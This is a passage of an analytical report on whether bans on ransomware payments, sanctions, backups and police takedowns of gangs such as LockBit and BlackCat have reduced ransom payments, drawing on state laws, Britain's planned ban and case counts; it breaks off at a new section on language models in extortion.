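| A payment harms others more than it saves the victim | Mostly not. Victims can estimate what refusing would cost them, but nobody has measured the harm to others |
| Many of the covered victims would otherwise pay | Roughly, from negotiators' cases and surveys |
| Covered victims obey | Only in part, because those who pay illegally will hide it |
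| The ban covers most of the attackers' targets | The law shows who is covered, but their share of attacks is uncertain |
| Attackers don't simply move to other victims | In part, by comparing attacks on covered and uncovered organisations |
| Attackers believe the ban will last | Only indirectly, from whether they keep attacking covered victims |

Compliance is especially hard to measure. After a ban, reported payments would fall whether victims had stopped paying or had only stopped reporting. If the ban covered most victims, blockchain data could partly distinguish the two. If reports fell sharply but just as much money kept reaching known ransomware addresses, many victims would probably be paying in secret. If the ban covered only public bodies, the change in total payments to those addresses would usually be too small to detect.

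## What happened where payments were banned?

North Carolina, Florida and Tennessee ban some of their public bodies from paying ransoms. Criminals still attack public bodies in at least North Carolina and Florida, and the known cases are too few to show whether the bans prevented other attacks. On 3 December 2026, Britain announced a much wider ban, which is not yet law. Governments have been trying to stop ransom payments to kidnappers for far longer, with mixed results.

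### What the American laws forbid

The state bans apply only to the public sector. Private companies in the United States can generally pay ransoms (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2024), although sanctions limit whom they may pay.

North Carolina passed the first state ban on ransomware payments in November 2021. The General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* (2021) bars state agencies, cities, counties, school districts and public colleges from paying an attacker who has encrypted their data and offered to decrypt it for a ransom. It also bars them from communicating with the attacker, so they cannot legally negotiate to buy time the way the city of New Bedford did in 2019. When attackers demanded $5.3 million, New Bedford offered $400,000 and restored its systems while the talks continued. It never paid, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware attacks on US government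 organizations have cost over $1.09 billion*.

North Carolina's law mentions only encryption, so on a plain reading it allows payments to a group that stole files without encrypting anything. If a group both steals and encrypts files, the ban covers any payment to it, even one meant only to keep the stolen files private.

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 534* (2024) uses nearly the same wording but does not forbid communication with attackers. It covers state bodies, including public universities, and expressly excludes their contractors, insurers and law firms. A contractor that holds a state agency's data could therefore pay a ransom without breaking this law. A similar case arose in Rhode Island in December 2024, when a group demanded $23 million for data from RIBridges, a state government system whose contractor was the consultancy Deloitte. Comparitech could not confirm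 whether anyone paid.

Florida's ban is broader in one respect. Florida Senate's *Ransomware incident compliance* (2023) provides that state agencies, counties and municipalities may not "pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand". Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) defines a ransomware incident to include demands for money to prevent the publication of data, if the attackers used software to get at it. The definition might not cover a thief who just logged in with a stolen password.

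| | North Carolina | Florida | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Who may not pay | State agencies, cities, counties, school districts, public colleges | State agencies, counties, municipalities | State bodies, including public universities |
| Does it forbid talking to attackers? | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| Does it cover data theft without encryption? | No | Yes, if the attackers used software | No |

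None of these provisions sets a penalty for paying. A North Carolina official told The Record that the state allows no exceptions, but a mayor who can't restore an emergency call centre may fear the outage more than a law with no stated penalty.

Other states have considered bans and rejected them or chosen something milder. By August 2022, bills in New York and Arizona had stalled, according to The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022). A Pennsylvania bill would have let public bodies pay if the governor declared a disaster. Ohio's 2025 law lets a local government pay only if its legislative body passes a resolution explaining why payment is in the community's interest, as Thompson Hine's *Ohio enacts law regulating ransomware payments and cybersecurity* describes. The resolution requirement makes payment slower and harder to hide, but a city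 that can't recover by itself can still pay.

### Attacks before and after the bans

Comparitech has published yearly counts of ransomware attacks on government organisations. Subtracting the North Carolina and Florida figures from the national total gives a comparison group.

| Year | North Carolina | Florida | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 8 | 104 |
| 2020 | 3 | 7 | 83 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 56 |
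| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| 2023 | 2 | 5 | 76 |
| 2024 | 2 | 8 | 78 |

Comparitech concludes that the bans had little effect, because attacks in both states fell and rose with the national trend. It dates both laws to 2021, but Florida's is from 2022, so Florida's low attack count for 2021 came before its ban.

The North Carolina figures look slightly better for the ban than Comparitech suggests. Attacks in the state fell by 50%, from ten in 2019–2021 to five in 2022–2024, while attacks in the rest of the country fell by 21%. But with so few cases, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large more than a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with the ban having done anything from cutting attacks by about 80% to almost doubling them.

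In Florida, attacks rose from an average of 5.7 a year in 2019–2021 to 6.5 in 2023–2024, while the average for the rest of the country fell from 81 to 77. Again, the numbers are too small to show that the ban made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. Comparitech gives no yearly counts for Tennessee, whose ban was less than a year old when the data ended.

A bigger problem is that Comparitech misses most attacks. North Carolina's technology department counted ten public bodies hit in the first half of 2022, according to Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022), while Comparitech lists one for the whole year. Five of the ten were school districts or colleges, which Comparitech may not count as government, but that still leaves five attacks in six months.

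The state's previous peak was 17 incidents, in 2020. At the rate of ten in half a year, the first year after the ban would set a new record of 20. However, the same law also required public bodies to report attacks to the state, so officials may have heard about a larger share of them.

The ban could also make attacks more visible if it led victims who would have paid to refuse. A count based on public reports could then rise without any increase in attacks, just as refusals raise leak-site counts.

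All ten of North Carolina's victims in early 2022 refused to pay, but this may be weak evidence that the law worked. Nationwide, Comparitech found 222 attacks in which a government body confirmed that it had not paid and 36 payments of a known size, which suggests a payment rate of about 14%. At that rate, ten victims would all refuse about 22% of the time without any ban. The real rate is probably higher, because public bodies are more willing to announce a refusal than a payment. Still, Allan Liska, a ransomware analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told The Record that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay. Banning them from paying therefore leaves attackers' income almost unchanged.

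The bans did not stop attackers from targeting these states. In July 2024 a group called RansomHub attacked the Florida Department of Health and published 100 gigabytes of data after the department did not pay. The breach exposed medical and other personal information about nearly 730,000 people.

### A comparison that could settle it

No published study appears to test the bans against a proper comparison group. The closest is a doctoral dissertation, *Cybersecurity Legislation and Ransomware Attacks in the United States, 2015-2019* (Skertic, 2021), which compared states' cybersecurity laws with the number of ransomware attacks on their public institutions. Skertic found no relationship between training laws and attacks, but states with laws that held institutions responsible for data breaches, often by making them disclose failures, had fewer attacks. States that pass such laws may differ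 in other ways, so the laws may not be the cause. The data also end two years before the first payment ban.

A similar study of the bans would need to compare public bodies under a ban with both public bodies in states without one and private firms in the same state. Suppose attacks on North Carolina's public bodies fell from 100 to 70, while attacks on its private firms, and on both groups in neighbouring states, fell by 20%. Without the ban, attacks on its public bodies would probably have fallen by 20% too, to 80. The ban's estimated effect is the further fall from 80 to 70, or 12.5%.

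If attacks on private firms in North Carolina rose compared with attacks on similar firms in neighbouring states, some of the apparent benefit to public bodies would reflect attackers switching targets.

Researchers would need confidential records, because the public counts are too small. Even if a ban halved attacks, a study would need about 49 cases before the ban and 24 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That would take about 15 years on each side of the ban at Comparitech's rate for North Carolina, or about three years at the state's own peak rate of 17 cases a year.

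All the states in the study would also have to collect reports in the same way. New York, which has no ban, is a promising comparison because a 2025 law requires its municipalities to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to disclose ransom payments, according to the New York State Senate's *New York Upgrades Its Firewall Against Cyberattacks*. That law came too late to provide data from before North Carolina's ban, but it could help in a study of the next state to adopt one.

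### Sanctions as a partial ban

American sanctions already forbid all victims from paying certain criminals. In September 2021 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control warned that it could penalise even victims who paid a sanctioned group without knowing who it was. It said it would normally refuse requests for permission to pay, but would treat prompt reports to the police as a strong reason for leniency.

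The state bans prohibit payments by certain victims, while sanctions prohibit payments to certain attackers, who can evade them by using another name. After OFAC sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, people linked to it switched between several kinds of ransomware and eventually used LockBit's. The security firm Mandiant concluded in 2022 that they had probably done so to avoid the sanctions.

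The switch suggests that sanctions influence some victims, since a group would have no reason to disguise itself if its victims ignored the rules. But it also suggests that sanctions on one group mostly divert payments to another name. Enforcement is another weakness. Britain has similar rules and has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but it did not open its first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

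### The British plan

Britain intends to go much further than the American states. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced a ban on payments by the whole public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by providers of critical national infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The ban will also cover data theft without encryption, and organisations that break it will face penalties including fines, according to BBC reporting cited in Zorz's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026).

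Organisations outside the ban may still pay a ransom, but they must tell the government within 24 hours of doing so, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*. Medium and large ones will also have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and again after 28 days.

None of these measures was in force as of 5 December 2026. The government planned to publish the details the following week in its delayed National Cyber Action Plan and to put the measures into law through its forthcoming National Security Bill.

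The plan is weaker than the one the government consulted on in 2025. A government paper for the UK Parliament lists the original proposals as a targeted ban, mandatory reporting and a "payment prevention regime" for all ransom payments. Under that regime, victims outside the ban would have told officials before paying, and officials could have blocked payments that broke sanctions law. Martin reports that the December announcement did not mention the regime.

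Dropping this scheme removes the best opportunity to stop the money. Criminals move most ransoms on so quickly that a report made 24 hours after payment will often arrive too late for investigators to seize anything. The report would still help them trace the money and identify more of the criminals' cryptocurrency addresses. With notice before payment, investigators could have warned exchanges and tried to arrange a freeze, though officials would have had to decide quickly while victims waited.

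The government also does not plan to publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered by the ban. It will tell the operators privately and says a public list would be a security risk. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, a government spokesperson did not answer.

Secrecy about who the ban covers matters less for hospitals, schools and councils, which attackers can easily recognise. For infrastructure operators, it prevents attackers from using a list to find firms that are free to pay, and it lets those firms claim that the law forbids payment. But attackers who can't tell which companies are covered have no particular reason to avoid them, so the ban protects covered companies mainly by lowering the average payment rate for British victims.

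That average may matter little to criminals who attack wherever they find a weakness. Zorz reports that participants in a 2025 workshop at the think tank RUSI thought UK victims were probably a single-digit percentage of the world total. If Britain has 5% of the world's targets, the ban covers a third of them, and everyone obeys it, a worldwide payment rate of 25% would fall only to about 24.6%. The ban could have a larger effect on groups that deliberately target British public services, but most of the evidence suggests that attackers are opportunistic.

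Exemptions may weaken the ban further. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* (2025) reports that security minister Dan Jarvis said the ban would have "national security exemptions". These would presumably apply when refusing to pay could do the most damage, for example by cutting off electricity, which is also when attackers have the most leverage.

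### What reporting laws can add

Australia has no general ban on ransom payments but requires some organisations to report them. Since May 2025, its Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million and operators of some critical infrastructure to tell the government within 72 hours of paying a ransom. A speaker in a UK parliamentary debate reported by Westminster Brief called the scheme successful so far, but there is little public evidence of how it has affected payments or attacks.

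If only victims who pay have to report, governments can count ransom payments but cannot calculate the share of victims who pay. The British rules could give a much better estimate of that share, because medium and large organisations would have to report attacks whether or not they paid. Governments would no longer have to rely on data from negotiators' clients or criminals' leak sites.

If Britain made reporting of attacks mandatory a year or more before it banned payments, researchers could compare attacks on organisations covered by the ban with attacks on those that aren't, before and after the ban began. If both rules begin on the same day, researchers will have no good baseline, and attacks may appear to rise because more of them are reported.

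### The case against bans

Critics of bans mostly agree that ransoms encourage crime, but they doubt a ban would stop payments, and they worry about victims who obey it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's Ransomware Task Force has not opposed a ban in principle. In 2024 its co-chairs set out 16 milestones that governments should reach before adopting one, including better preparation by likely victims and more help for those under attack. Government Technology reports that one co-chair, Jen Ellis, had earlier said standalone state bans were unlikely to have much effect. Ellis expected attackers to respond to a national ban by focusing on the victims least able to refuse to pay, namely small firms that would otherwise go bankrupt and essential services that can't shut down.

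North Carolina did not meet these conditions, because the bill that banned payments included no new money for security. It did offer victims practical help from a task force that includes the state's National Guard. Liska called such laws "all stick and no carrot". Britain's announcement comes with £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban will not cover. A separate £154 million for cyber defence may do more for public bodies.

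Refusing to pay can be very expensive for unprepared victims. Suffolk County in New York refused even after attackers cut their demand from $2.5 million to $500,000, and then spent $17.4 million on recovery. Baltimore spent $18.2 million after rejecting a demand for about $76,000. Paying would have saved less than these comparisons suggest, because about $12 million of Suffolk's bill was for new hardware, and a victim that receives a decryption key must still investigate the break-in and secure its network.

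The town of Colonie, New York, spent about $50,000 on a secure backup system three years before attackers demanded $400,000. The town refused to pay, kept running, and reset all 500 of its computers in about two weeks. Skertic uses the case to show the value of preparation.

But a backup may fail when a victim needs it. Jason Kikta, an adviser to the Institute for Security and Technology, described a company that had tested various ways of restoring its systems, but never all at once. During an attack, it discovered that a full recovery would take months, longer than it could survive.

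Waivers for such companies would be hard to run. Kikta found that the United States averaged slightly more than eight known victims of ransomware and data extortion per working day in 2023, or about 2,000 for the year. Not all would apply for a waiver, but many attacks never become public, so Kikta thought eight requests a day might be about right. Officials would have to rule on most requests within 24 hours, and rejected companies might sue.

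Under any ban, victims might pay in secret. Liska gave the example of a school that pays through an incident-response firm and records the ransom as part of a monthly fee. The criminals would then have proof that the school had broken the law and could demand more money to keep quiet. Silas Cutler, another adviser to the institute, expected the same to happen to small-business owners who paid without knowing about a ban.

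This danger also gives victims a reason to obey the ban. A school that knows paying would give criminals permanent evidence of a crime should be less willing to pay, particularly if it can report the attack without punishment. A ban that victims don't know about is the worst outcome, because it creates the danger without discouraging payment.

In a 2025 survey by Commvault, which sells data-recovery software, three-quarters of British business leaders said they would pay to save their company even if a ban meant they risked criminal penalties. If only a quarter of would-be payers obeyed a ban that covered everyone, a 25% payment rate would fall to about 19%, still several times the break-even rate. Actual compliance would probably be higher, because most victims don't face the emergency described in the question, and it is easier to say one would break the law than to do it. Lawyers, banks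 and negotiation firms might also refuse to help with an illegal payment. Britain's planned ban would not cover most private companies, so the survey is a better argument against extending the ban to them than against the current plan.

Brett Callow, then at the security firm Emsisoft, argued that ransomware groups have an interest in attacking states with bans, because a fall in attacks would encourage other states to pass their own. That motive might influence one dominant group, but an affiliate choosing the next victim would do all the work of an unprofitable attack and get very little of the benefit from discouraging new laws. Opportunism is a simpler explanation for the attacks that continued.

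### Older evidence from kidnapping

Italy tried a near-complete ban on ransom payments. A 1991 law required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and close relatives so that the family couldn't raise a ransom, although a judge could allow a payment as part of a police operation. The law also banned kidnapping insurance.

Ransom kidnappings became rare in Italy over the following decade. But they had peaked in the 1970s and already fallen a long way by 1991, and police were also getting better at catching kidnappers. The law's effect is hard to separate from these changes without a similar country that had no such law to compare with Italy. The recorded figures may also exaggerate the fall, because the freeze gave families a reason not to call the police.

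Italy tried to block the money before the family could hand it over, whereas the American state bans mainly rely on the victim to obey. A closer equivalent of Italy's approach for ransomware would require exchanges and negotiation firms to hold a suspected ransom until officials had checked it, much as Britain's abandoned scheme might have done.

Studies of terrorism provide better statistics but do not test a ban directly. In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. Using a model that allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to change over time, they estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group. For 1978 to 2013, the estimated increase was 26% to 57%.

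*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reviewed the history and earlier research for the RAND Corporation and found little persuasive evidence that the U.S. policy of refusing concessions protects Americans. Kidnappers often seize whoever is available, and some want publicity or a political result more than money.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brandt and colleagues measured whether successful kidnappings lead to more kidnappings, while Jenkins asked whether one country's refusal to pay makes its own citizens safer. Payments could encourage kidnapping worldwide even if kidnappers rarely check a hostage's nationality or know the policy of the hostage's government.

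Ransomware probably works much the same way. Criminals who scan the internet for weak networks may attack a North Carolina county without knowing about the state's law, and learn of it only when the county refuses to answer. Ransomware groups pursue money more consistently than terrorists do, so they should respond more to a ban that covers enough of their victims. They can also attack far more targets at once than a kidnapper can, so a few victims who are sure to refuse matter much less to them.

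## What else could have reduced payments?

Most of the fall in ransomware payments probably has little to do with payment controls. Two of the largest gangs collapsed in 2024, and no single gang fully replaced them. Many victims of data theft have also learned that paying to keep the stolen data private achieves little. Victims with working backups rarely need to buy a decryption key.

### What each explanation predicts

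| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Better backups and incident response | Fewer victims with encrypted files pay, but payments over stolen data alone hardly change |
| Insurers' requirements | Insured victims refuse more often than similar uninsured ones |
| Police action against gangs | Payments drop soon after an operation, mostly to the gang that police targeted |
| Distrust of criminals' promises | Payments to suppress stolen data fall more than payments for decryption keys |
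| A shift to smaller victims | Ransoms shrink, but the payment rate need not fall |
| A shift to data theft | The overall payment rate falls, even if each kind of victim pays as often as before |
| Payment controls | Refusals rise where the law forbids payment, or payments fall after sanctions and seizures |

FinCEN's figures show that payments fell in 2024 because ransoms were smaller, and hardly at all because there were fewer incidents. That pattern fits the loss of gangs that collected very large ransoms, which would have lowered the average payment. Better backups, greater distrust or a ban would mainly have reduced the number of victims who paid.

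A shift to smaller victims would also lower the average payment, but it can't easily explain a falling payment rate. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang attacks mid-sized companies in bulk. Such attacks generally bring lower demands but a higher payment rate than average.

The shift to data theft explains only a little of the fall in the payment rate. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports that in the third quarter of 2025, 19% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft alone paid, compared with 23% of all its clients. If half of the cases involved only theft, victims in the other half must have paid 27% of the time. If theft-only cases had instead made up a tenth of the total, and each group had paid at the same rate as before, the overall rate would have been 26%. Even such a large shift to data theft would therefore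 lower the rate by only about three percentage points.

### Backups, incident response and insurance

The best evidence on backups comes from the Netherlands. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, using records from the Dutch police and an incident-response firm. About 25% of the victims (119) paid. Victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay. Partial or damaged backups made no detectable difference to payment compared with having none.

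GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims* reports that recoverable backups make victims 27 times less likely to pay. If 30% of victims without recoverable backups paid and almost none of the others did, each ten-point rise in the share of victims with recoverable backups would lower the payment rate by about three points. Backups could therefore explain a substantial fall in the payment rate, but only if many more victims now have recoverable ones.

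There is little sign in the Sophos surveys that better backups have reduced payments, since about half of victims with encrypted files still pay. Attackers also try to destroy backups before encrypting files, so a company that has invested in backups may still be unable to use them.

Incident-response firms have a less obvious effect. In the Dutch data, victims who hired one were more likely to negotiate and to receive a discount, but not significantly more or less likely to pay after controlling for other factors. An earlier analysis reported by The Record found that companies with outside responders were the most willing to pay. Companies in serious trouble are more likely to hire help, so this doesn't show that responders encourage payment.

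Insurers can require customers to keep tested backups, which should make insured victims better able to refuse to pay. The Dutch data show no effect of insurance on whether victims paid. Meurs and colleagues suggest that the effects of cover for the ransom and cover for lost income cancel each other out. Among victims who paid, insured ones paid 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones.

These results don't rule out insurers' requirements as a cause of the later fall in payments. The Dutch records show whether a victim was insured but not what the insurer required, and they end before payments peaked in 2023.

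### Clop's five campaigns

The Clop gang (also written CL0P) provides a better test, because it has repeated almost the same crime five times. In each campaign it exploited a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker, in a product that many companies used to store or transfer files. It then copied their data and demanded money not to publish it. Clop encrypted nothing, so backups couldn't help the victims, and a shift from encryption to data theft can't explain any change in payments between campaigns.

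Coveware estimates that about 25% of victims paid in the 2021 campaign and that the payment rate later collapsed. GuidePoint Security's *The Economics of Clop's Zero-Day Campaigns* instead counts the payments its analysts could confirm on the blockchain.

| Product and date | Organisations affected | Share that paid, according to Coveware | Payments that GuidePoint Security confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
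| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | No figure |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 3, worth $5.3 million |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 6, worth at least $34.3 million |
| Cleo, 2024–25 | More than 350 | None among Coveware's cases | 9, worth $12.4 million |
| Oracle, 2025 | More than 230, according to Clop | Among the lowest; no figure | 1, worth $3 million |

The two sources are hard to reconcile. Coveware's percentages imply 20 to 30 payers in the GoAnywhere campaign and 50 to 75 in the MOVEit campaign, far more than GuidePoint Security found. But GuidePoint Security found nine payers in the Cleo campaign, where Coveware saw none. Coveware knows whether its own clients paid but has to estimate how many other victims did, while blockchain tracing misses payments to unknown addresses.

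The share of victims confirmed to have paid did not fall steadily. It was about 2.3% for GoAnywhere, 0.2% for MOVEit, 2.6% for Cleo and 0.4% for Oracle. The claim that payment collapsed after 2021 therefore depends heavily on Coveware's estimates for the two earliest campaigns.

Still, payments probably did fall a lot. The Oracle campaign gave Clop nearly ideal conditions for extortion, because the data were often sensitive and victims generally couldn't work out what Clop had taken. Coveware argues that many victims would have paid under these conditions in 2021, but in 2025 few even replied to Clop.

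Part of the fall in payments between GoAnywhere and MOVEit must have another cause, since the campaigns were only a few months apart and companies can't have changed their attitudes that quickly. The MOVEit victim count includes organisations that Clop reached indirectly, many of which probably had little to lose. Many victims could also work out which files Clop had copied without asking the group.

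Coveware's main explanation for the longer-term decline is that companies now understand that paying doesn't remove their legal duty to tell customers and regulators about a breach, and doesn't reliably prevent lawsuits or a later leak. In 2021 regulators were still working out how to apply breach-notification rules. Disclosure laws may therefore have reduced payments more than payment controls did, by making an attacker's silence less valuable to victims.

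No general payment ban was in force during any of these campaigns. Authorities did seize some of Clop's cryptocurrency, which let Maastricht University recover a ransom at a profit because Bitcoin had risen. That didn't stop the gang. It had listed 131 victims before the seizure and listed another 399 by March 2024, according to Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*

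A low payment rate also doesn't guarantee a low income. Clop raised its demands in the MOVEit campaign, and Coveware forecast that a few very large payments could bring in as much as $100 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Clop Could Make $100m from MOVEit Campaign*. Confirmed payments alone were more than six times the GoAnywhere total.

### Paying for silence

Some victims of data theft still pay large sums. In October 2026 an unidentified source published thousands of internal messages from the Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang that steals files without encrypting them. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) found about 50 organisations in the records, mostly law firms, and roughly $200 million in claimed settlements. In one negotiation, the victim raised its offer from $100,000 to $3.5 million, and the records later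 list a $6 million settlement.

*Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports that, by the criminals' own figures, 27 law firms paid the $207 million over six months. That total would average $7.7 million per firm and equal a quarter of all the ransoms Chainalysis has counted for 2025. Chainalysis linked leaked addresses to known extortions by the group but couldn't confirm the total.

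According to Coveware, the leak named several victims that had paid to keep their breaches secret. Some of the organisations in the files had never publicly acknowledged a breach. The gang's own records of the payments became public, though the gang doesn't seem to have broken its promise by publishing the victims' data. A victim that pays a gang with a good reputation still runs the risk that the gang's records will leak.

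Distrust had not stopped these victims from paying. One law firm told the gang that its executives had authorised $1 million, but it wanted proof that every copy of its data would be destroyed. The firm cited evidence that another gang, LockBit, had kept data after victims paid. Law firms hold other people's secrets, so they may pay for even a modest chance of preventing publication.

The leak came too late to explain any of the fall in payments up to 2025, though it may discourage victims from paying from now on. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler methods as a result. That could mean more encryption, which would make backups more important again.

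Victims who need a decryption key have had less reason to distrust attackers. Of the 119 payers in the Dutch study, three received no key, eight received one that was late or worked poorly, and nine faced a demand for more money. None of those further demands involved undeleted data. But victims can't confirm that files were deleted the way they can test a key, so distrust should reduce payments for silence the most.

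### LockBit and BlackCat

LockBit accounted for 25% of the victims on leak sites in 2023, and its closest rival, ALPHV/BlackCat, accounted for 12%, according to Computer Weekly's *The LockBit takedown one year on*. By the spring of 2024, police had crippled LockBit, and BlackCat had disappeared.

In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency announced that Operation Cronos, which it led, had infiltrated the LockBit gang's systems and taken over its leak site. Investigators identified 194 affiliates and confirmed that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid.

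The operation made affiliates less willing to work with LockBit and victims less willing to pay it. By May 2024, the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69 and monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79% between the first and second halves of 2024, according to Chainalysis figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands*.

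LockBit returned after the police operation with a weaker workforce. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reports 75 users on the gang's management panel, which was hacked in 2025. The gang had labelled 62 of them as newbies. Judging by their usernames, at least seven users had probably worked for LockBit before the police operation. In the third quarter of 2026, LockBit dropped out of the ten most active gangs. According to Pogorelec, researchers suggested that its former affiliates had found new partners and saw no reason to return.

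Police took down BlackCat's site and released a decryption tool in December 2023, but the gang kept listing victims at nearly the same monthly rate. It had listed 687 over about two years before the operation, and it listed 64 more in the roughly two and a half months to early March 2024. The second figure is 91% lower mainly because it covers a much shorter period.

BlackCat ended in an apparent exit scam. After an attack on the American payments processor Change Healthcare, the group's operators cheated their affiliates and vanished. Police pressure may have encouraged them to leave, but the chance to keep a large ransom may have too.

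BlackCat's disappearance could account for about 40% of the fall in payments in 2024, if no other gang took its place. FinCEN counted $395 million in payments to the gang, or about $15 million a month over the 26 months before it vanished. At that rate, BlackCat would have collected about $150 million more in the rest of 2024. FinCEN's total fell by about $366 million that year.

Other gangs took over some of LockBit and BlackCat's business. Information Age's *Stopping ransom gangs* notes that RansomHub, Black Basta and Medusa became more active. *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies (ODNI), attributes about 10% of that year's attacks in the United States to RansomHub, and 13% of those elsewhere. But Lizzie Cookson of Coveware said that no group had quickly absorbed the two gangs' market share, according to Gizmodo's *A Lot of People Just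 Refused to Make Ransomware Payments in 2024*.

The timing also fits, allowing for a delay. Payments in 2024 were on course to exceed those of earlier years until July, when they began to drop sharply. Affiliates needed time to find new gangs, and victims attacked before the collapse may have paid months later. Koven, a researcher at Chainalysis, told The Record that both collapses had also made victims less willing to trust criminals, but called the improvement "extremely fragile".

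Police operations do not always work this well. Meurs and colleagues reviewed 29 interventions against ransomware gangs up to March 2024. In 12 cases the gang had already stopped or changed its name. Of the other 17, seven were followed by the gang stopping, two by a change of name and eight by more attacks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study's baseline assumes that no gang would have closed without police action, and many do.

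A later study, *Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups* (Meurs, 2025), handled this better by modelling how long the leak sites of 176 gangs survived. It found that police action and internal disputes each shortened a site's life, and that the two together had the strongest effect.

### Why attacks can rise while payments fall

The collapse of large gangs leaves many hackers looking for work. The incident-response firm S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Ransomware has since become much more fragmented. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten most active groups' share of listed victims fell from 71% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the third. In the third quarter, 117 groups claimed victims, 42 of them for the first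 time.

New groups can carry out many attacks but collect little money. Even at LockBit in its best years, up to 114 of the 194 affiliates never received a ransom. Some newcomers also use badly written software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* mentions a strain called VolkLocker, whose flaws let some victims recover their files for free. A new group has no record of keeping its promises, which gives victims another reason to refuse to pay.

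Cheaper attacks also lower the payment rate. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies and 300 pay. Attacks then become cheaper, so gangs attack another 500 companies that weren't worth attacking before, and only 50 of those pay. The payment rate drops from 30% to 23%, even though none of the original 1,000 companies behaves differently. If the extra victims pay small ransoms and some large gangs disappear, total payments can stay flat or fall.

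A gang may also respond to refusals by attacking more often. It needs 25 victims to collect ten ransoms if 40% pay, and 50 if 20% pay. It can keep doing this as long as the payment rate stays above the break-even rate, and even 20% is above it. A fall in payments will reduce the number of attacks only when criminals find better uses for their time.

### How much credit do payment controls deserve?

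Payment controls probably explain less than a fifth of the fall in payments since 2023, and possibly almost none. Laundering costs and seizures reduce what criminals keep, but the victim has already paid by then. This lowers total payments only if criminals respond by attacking less, and attacks have increased. The American state bans cover public bodies that rarely paid anyway.

Sanctions are the most likely other cause. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned LockBit's leader on 7 May 2024, which made paying the gang legally risky, and its income then fell sharply. Prosecutors say LockBit took in at least $500 million, or about $10 million a month over roughly four years. If it had earned nothing after the sanctions, it would have lost about $80 million by the end of 2024, roughly a quarter of that year's fall in Chainalysis's total for ransomware payments.

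That is a generous upper estimate, though LockBit may have been earning more than its average. Police had already exposed the gang and driven away most of its affiliates before the sanctions began. In the review of 29 interventions, four of the five that relied on sanctions alone came after the targeted gang had stopped or changed its name. Of the two cryptocurrency freezes, one came too late and the other was against Clop, which kept operating.

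The estimate could be too low if payments would otherwise have grown. Sanctions on exchanges, for example, may have discouraged some people from joining gangs, an effect that counting ransoms would not reveal. Tracing may also have contributed indirectly to later arrests by helping police identify gang members.

Separating the causes would require records of individual attacks, including those where the victim refused to pay. Each record would need to show the victim's size, whether the attackers encrypted files, whether the backups worked, what the insurer required, and whether the gang was under sanctions at the time. It should also include the victim's reason for paying or refusing, recorded before the outcome was known.

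As with the state bans, researchers could then compare the change in payment rate among a sanctioned gang's victims with the change among similar victims of a gang that isn't under sanctions. Using insurers' claims files, they could similarly compare customers who renewed their policies just before a new backup requirement with those who renewed just after.

Much of this information already exists, but insurers, police forces and response firms hold it separately. Only one member of the Dutch team had full access to the case files, and the team couldn't share them. Britain's planned reporting rules could fill part of the gap if the forms cover backups, insurance and reasons for refusing to pay, as well as the payment itself.

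## What have language models changed in extortion by criminals?

Language models have made extortion less work for criminals. One person with a model can break into many organisations, sort the stolen files and write a separate demand to each victim. It is much less clear that this makes victims pay more, or pay more often. Most of the evidence from 2026 covers break-ins and does not show what the attackers did with the data.

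### One criminal and 17 organisations

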